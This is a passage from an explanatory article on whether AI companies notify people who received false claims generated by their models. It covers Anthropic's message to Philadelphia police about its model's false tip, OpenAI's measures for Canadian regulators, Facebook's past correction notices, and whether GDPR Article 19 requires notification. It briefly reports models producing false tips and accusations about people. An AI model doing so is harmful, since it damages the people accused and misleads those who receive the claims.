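No AI developer appears to routinely send corrections to people who saw a false claim. Anthropic messaged the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, but that case involved a single known recipient. The measures OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators all concern future answers. No law passed in 2025 or 2026 appears to require AI companies to notify people who saw a false accusation, although legislators are producing AI bills so quickly that a narrow or local rule could exist.

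Cost can't be the whole explanation. Avaaz cites a Bloomberg report that Facebook once tracked rumours about itself and showed its own corrections to users who had shared them. A large company can evidently find the people who shared a falsehood when its own reputation is at stake.

Article 19 of the GDPR may already require companies in Europe to notify users of corrections, if regulators count users as recipients and blocking an answer as erasure or rectification. The Irish regulator could decide both questions in Holmen's case, but it may decide neither because noyb barely raises notification in its complaint. In the United States, someone who writes to a company about a false answer can ask it to notify the people who received it, and in North Dakota or Washington the company might save money by agreeing.
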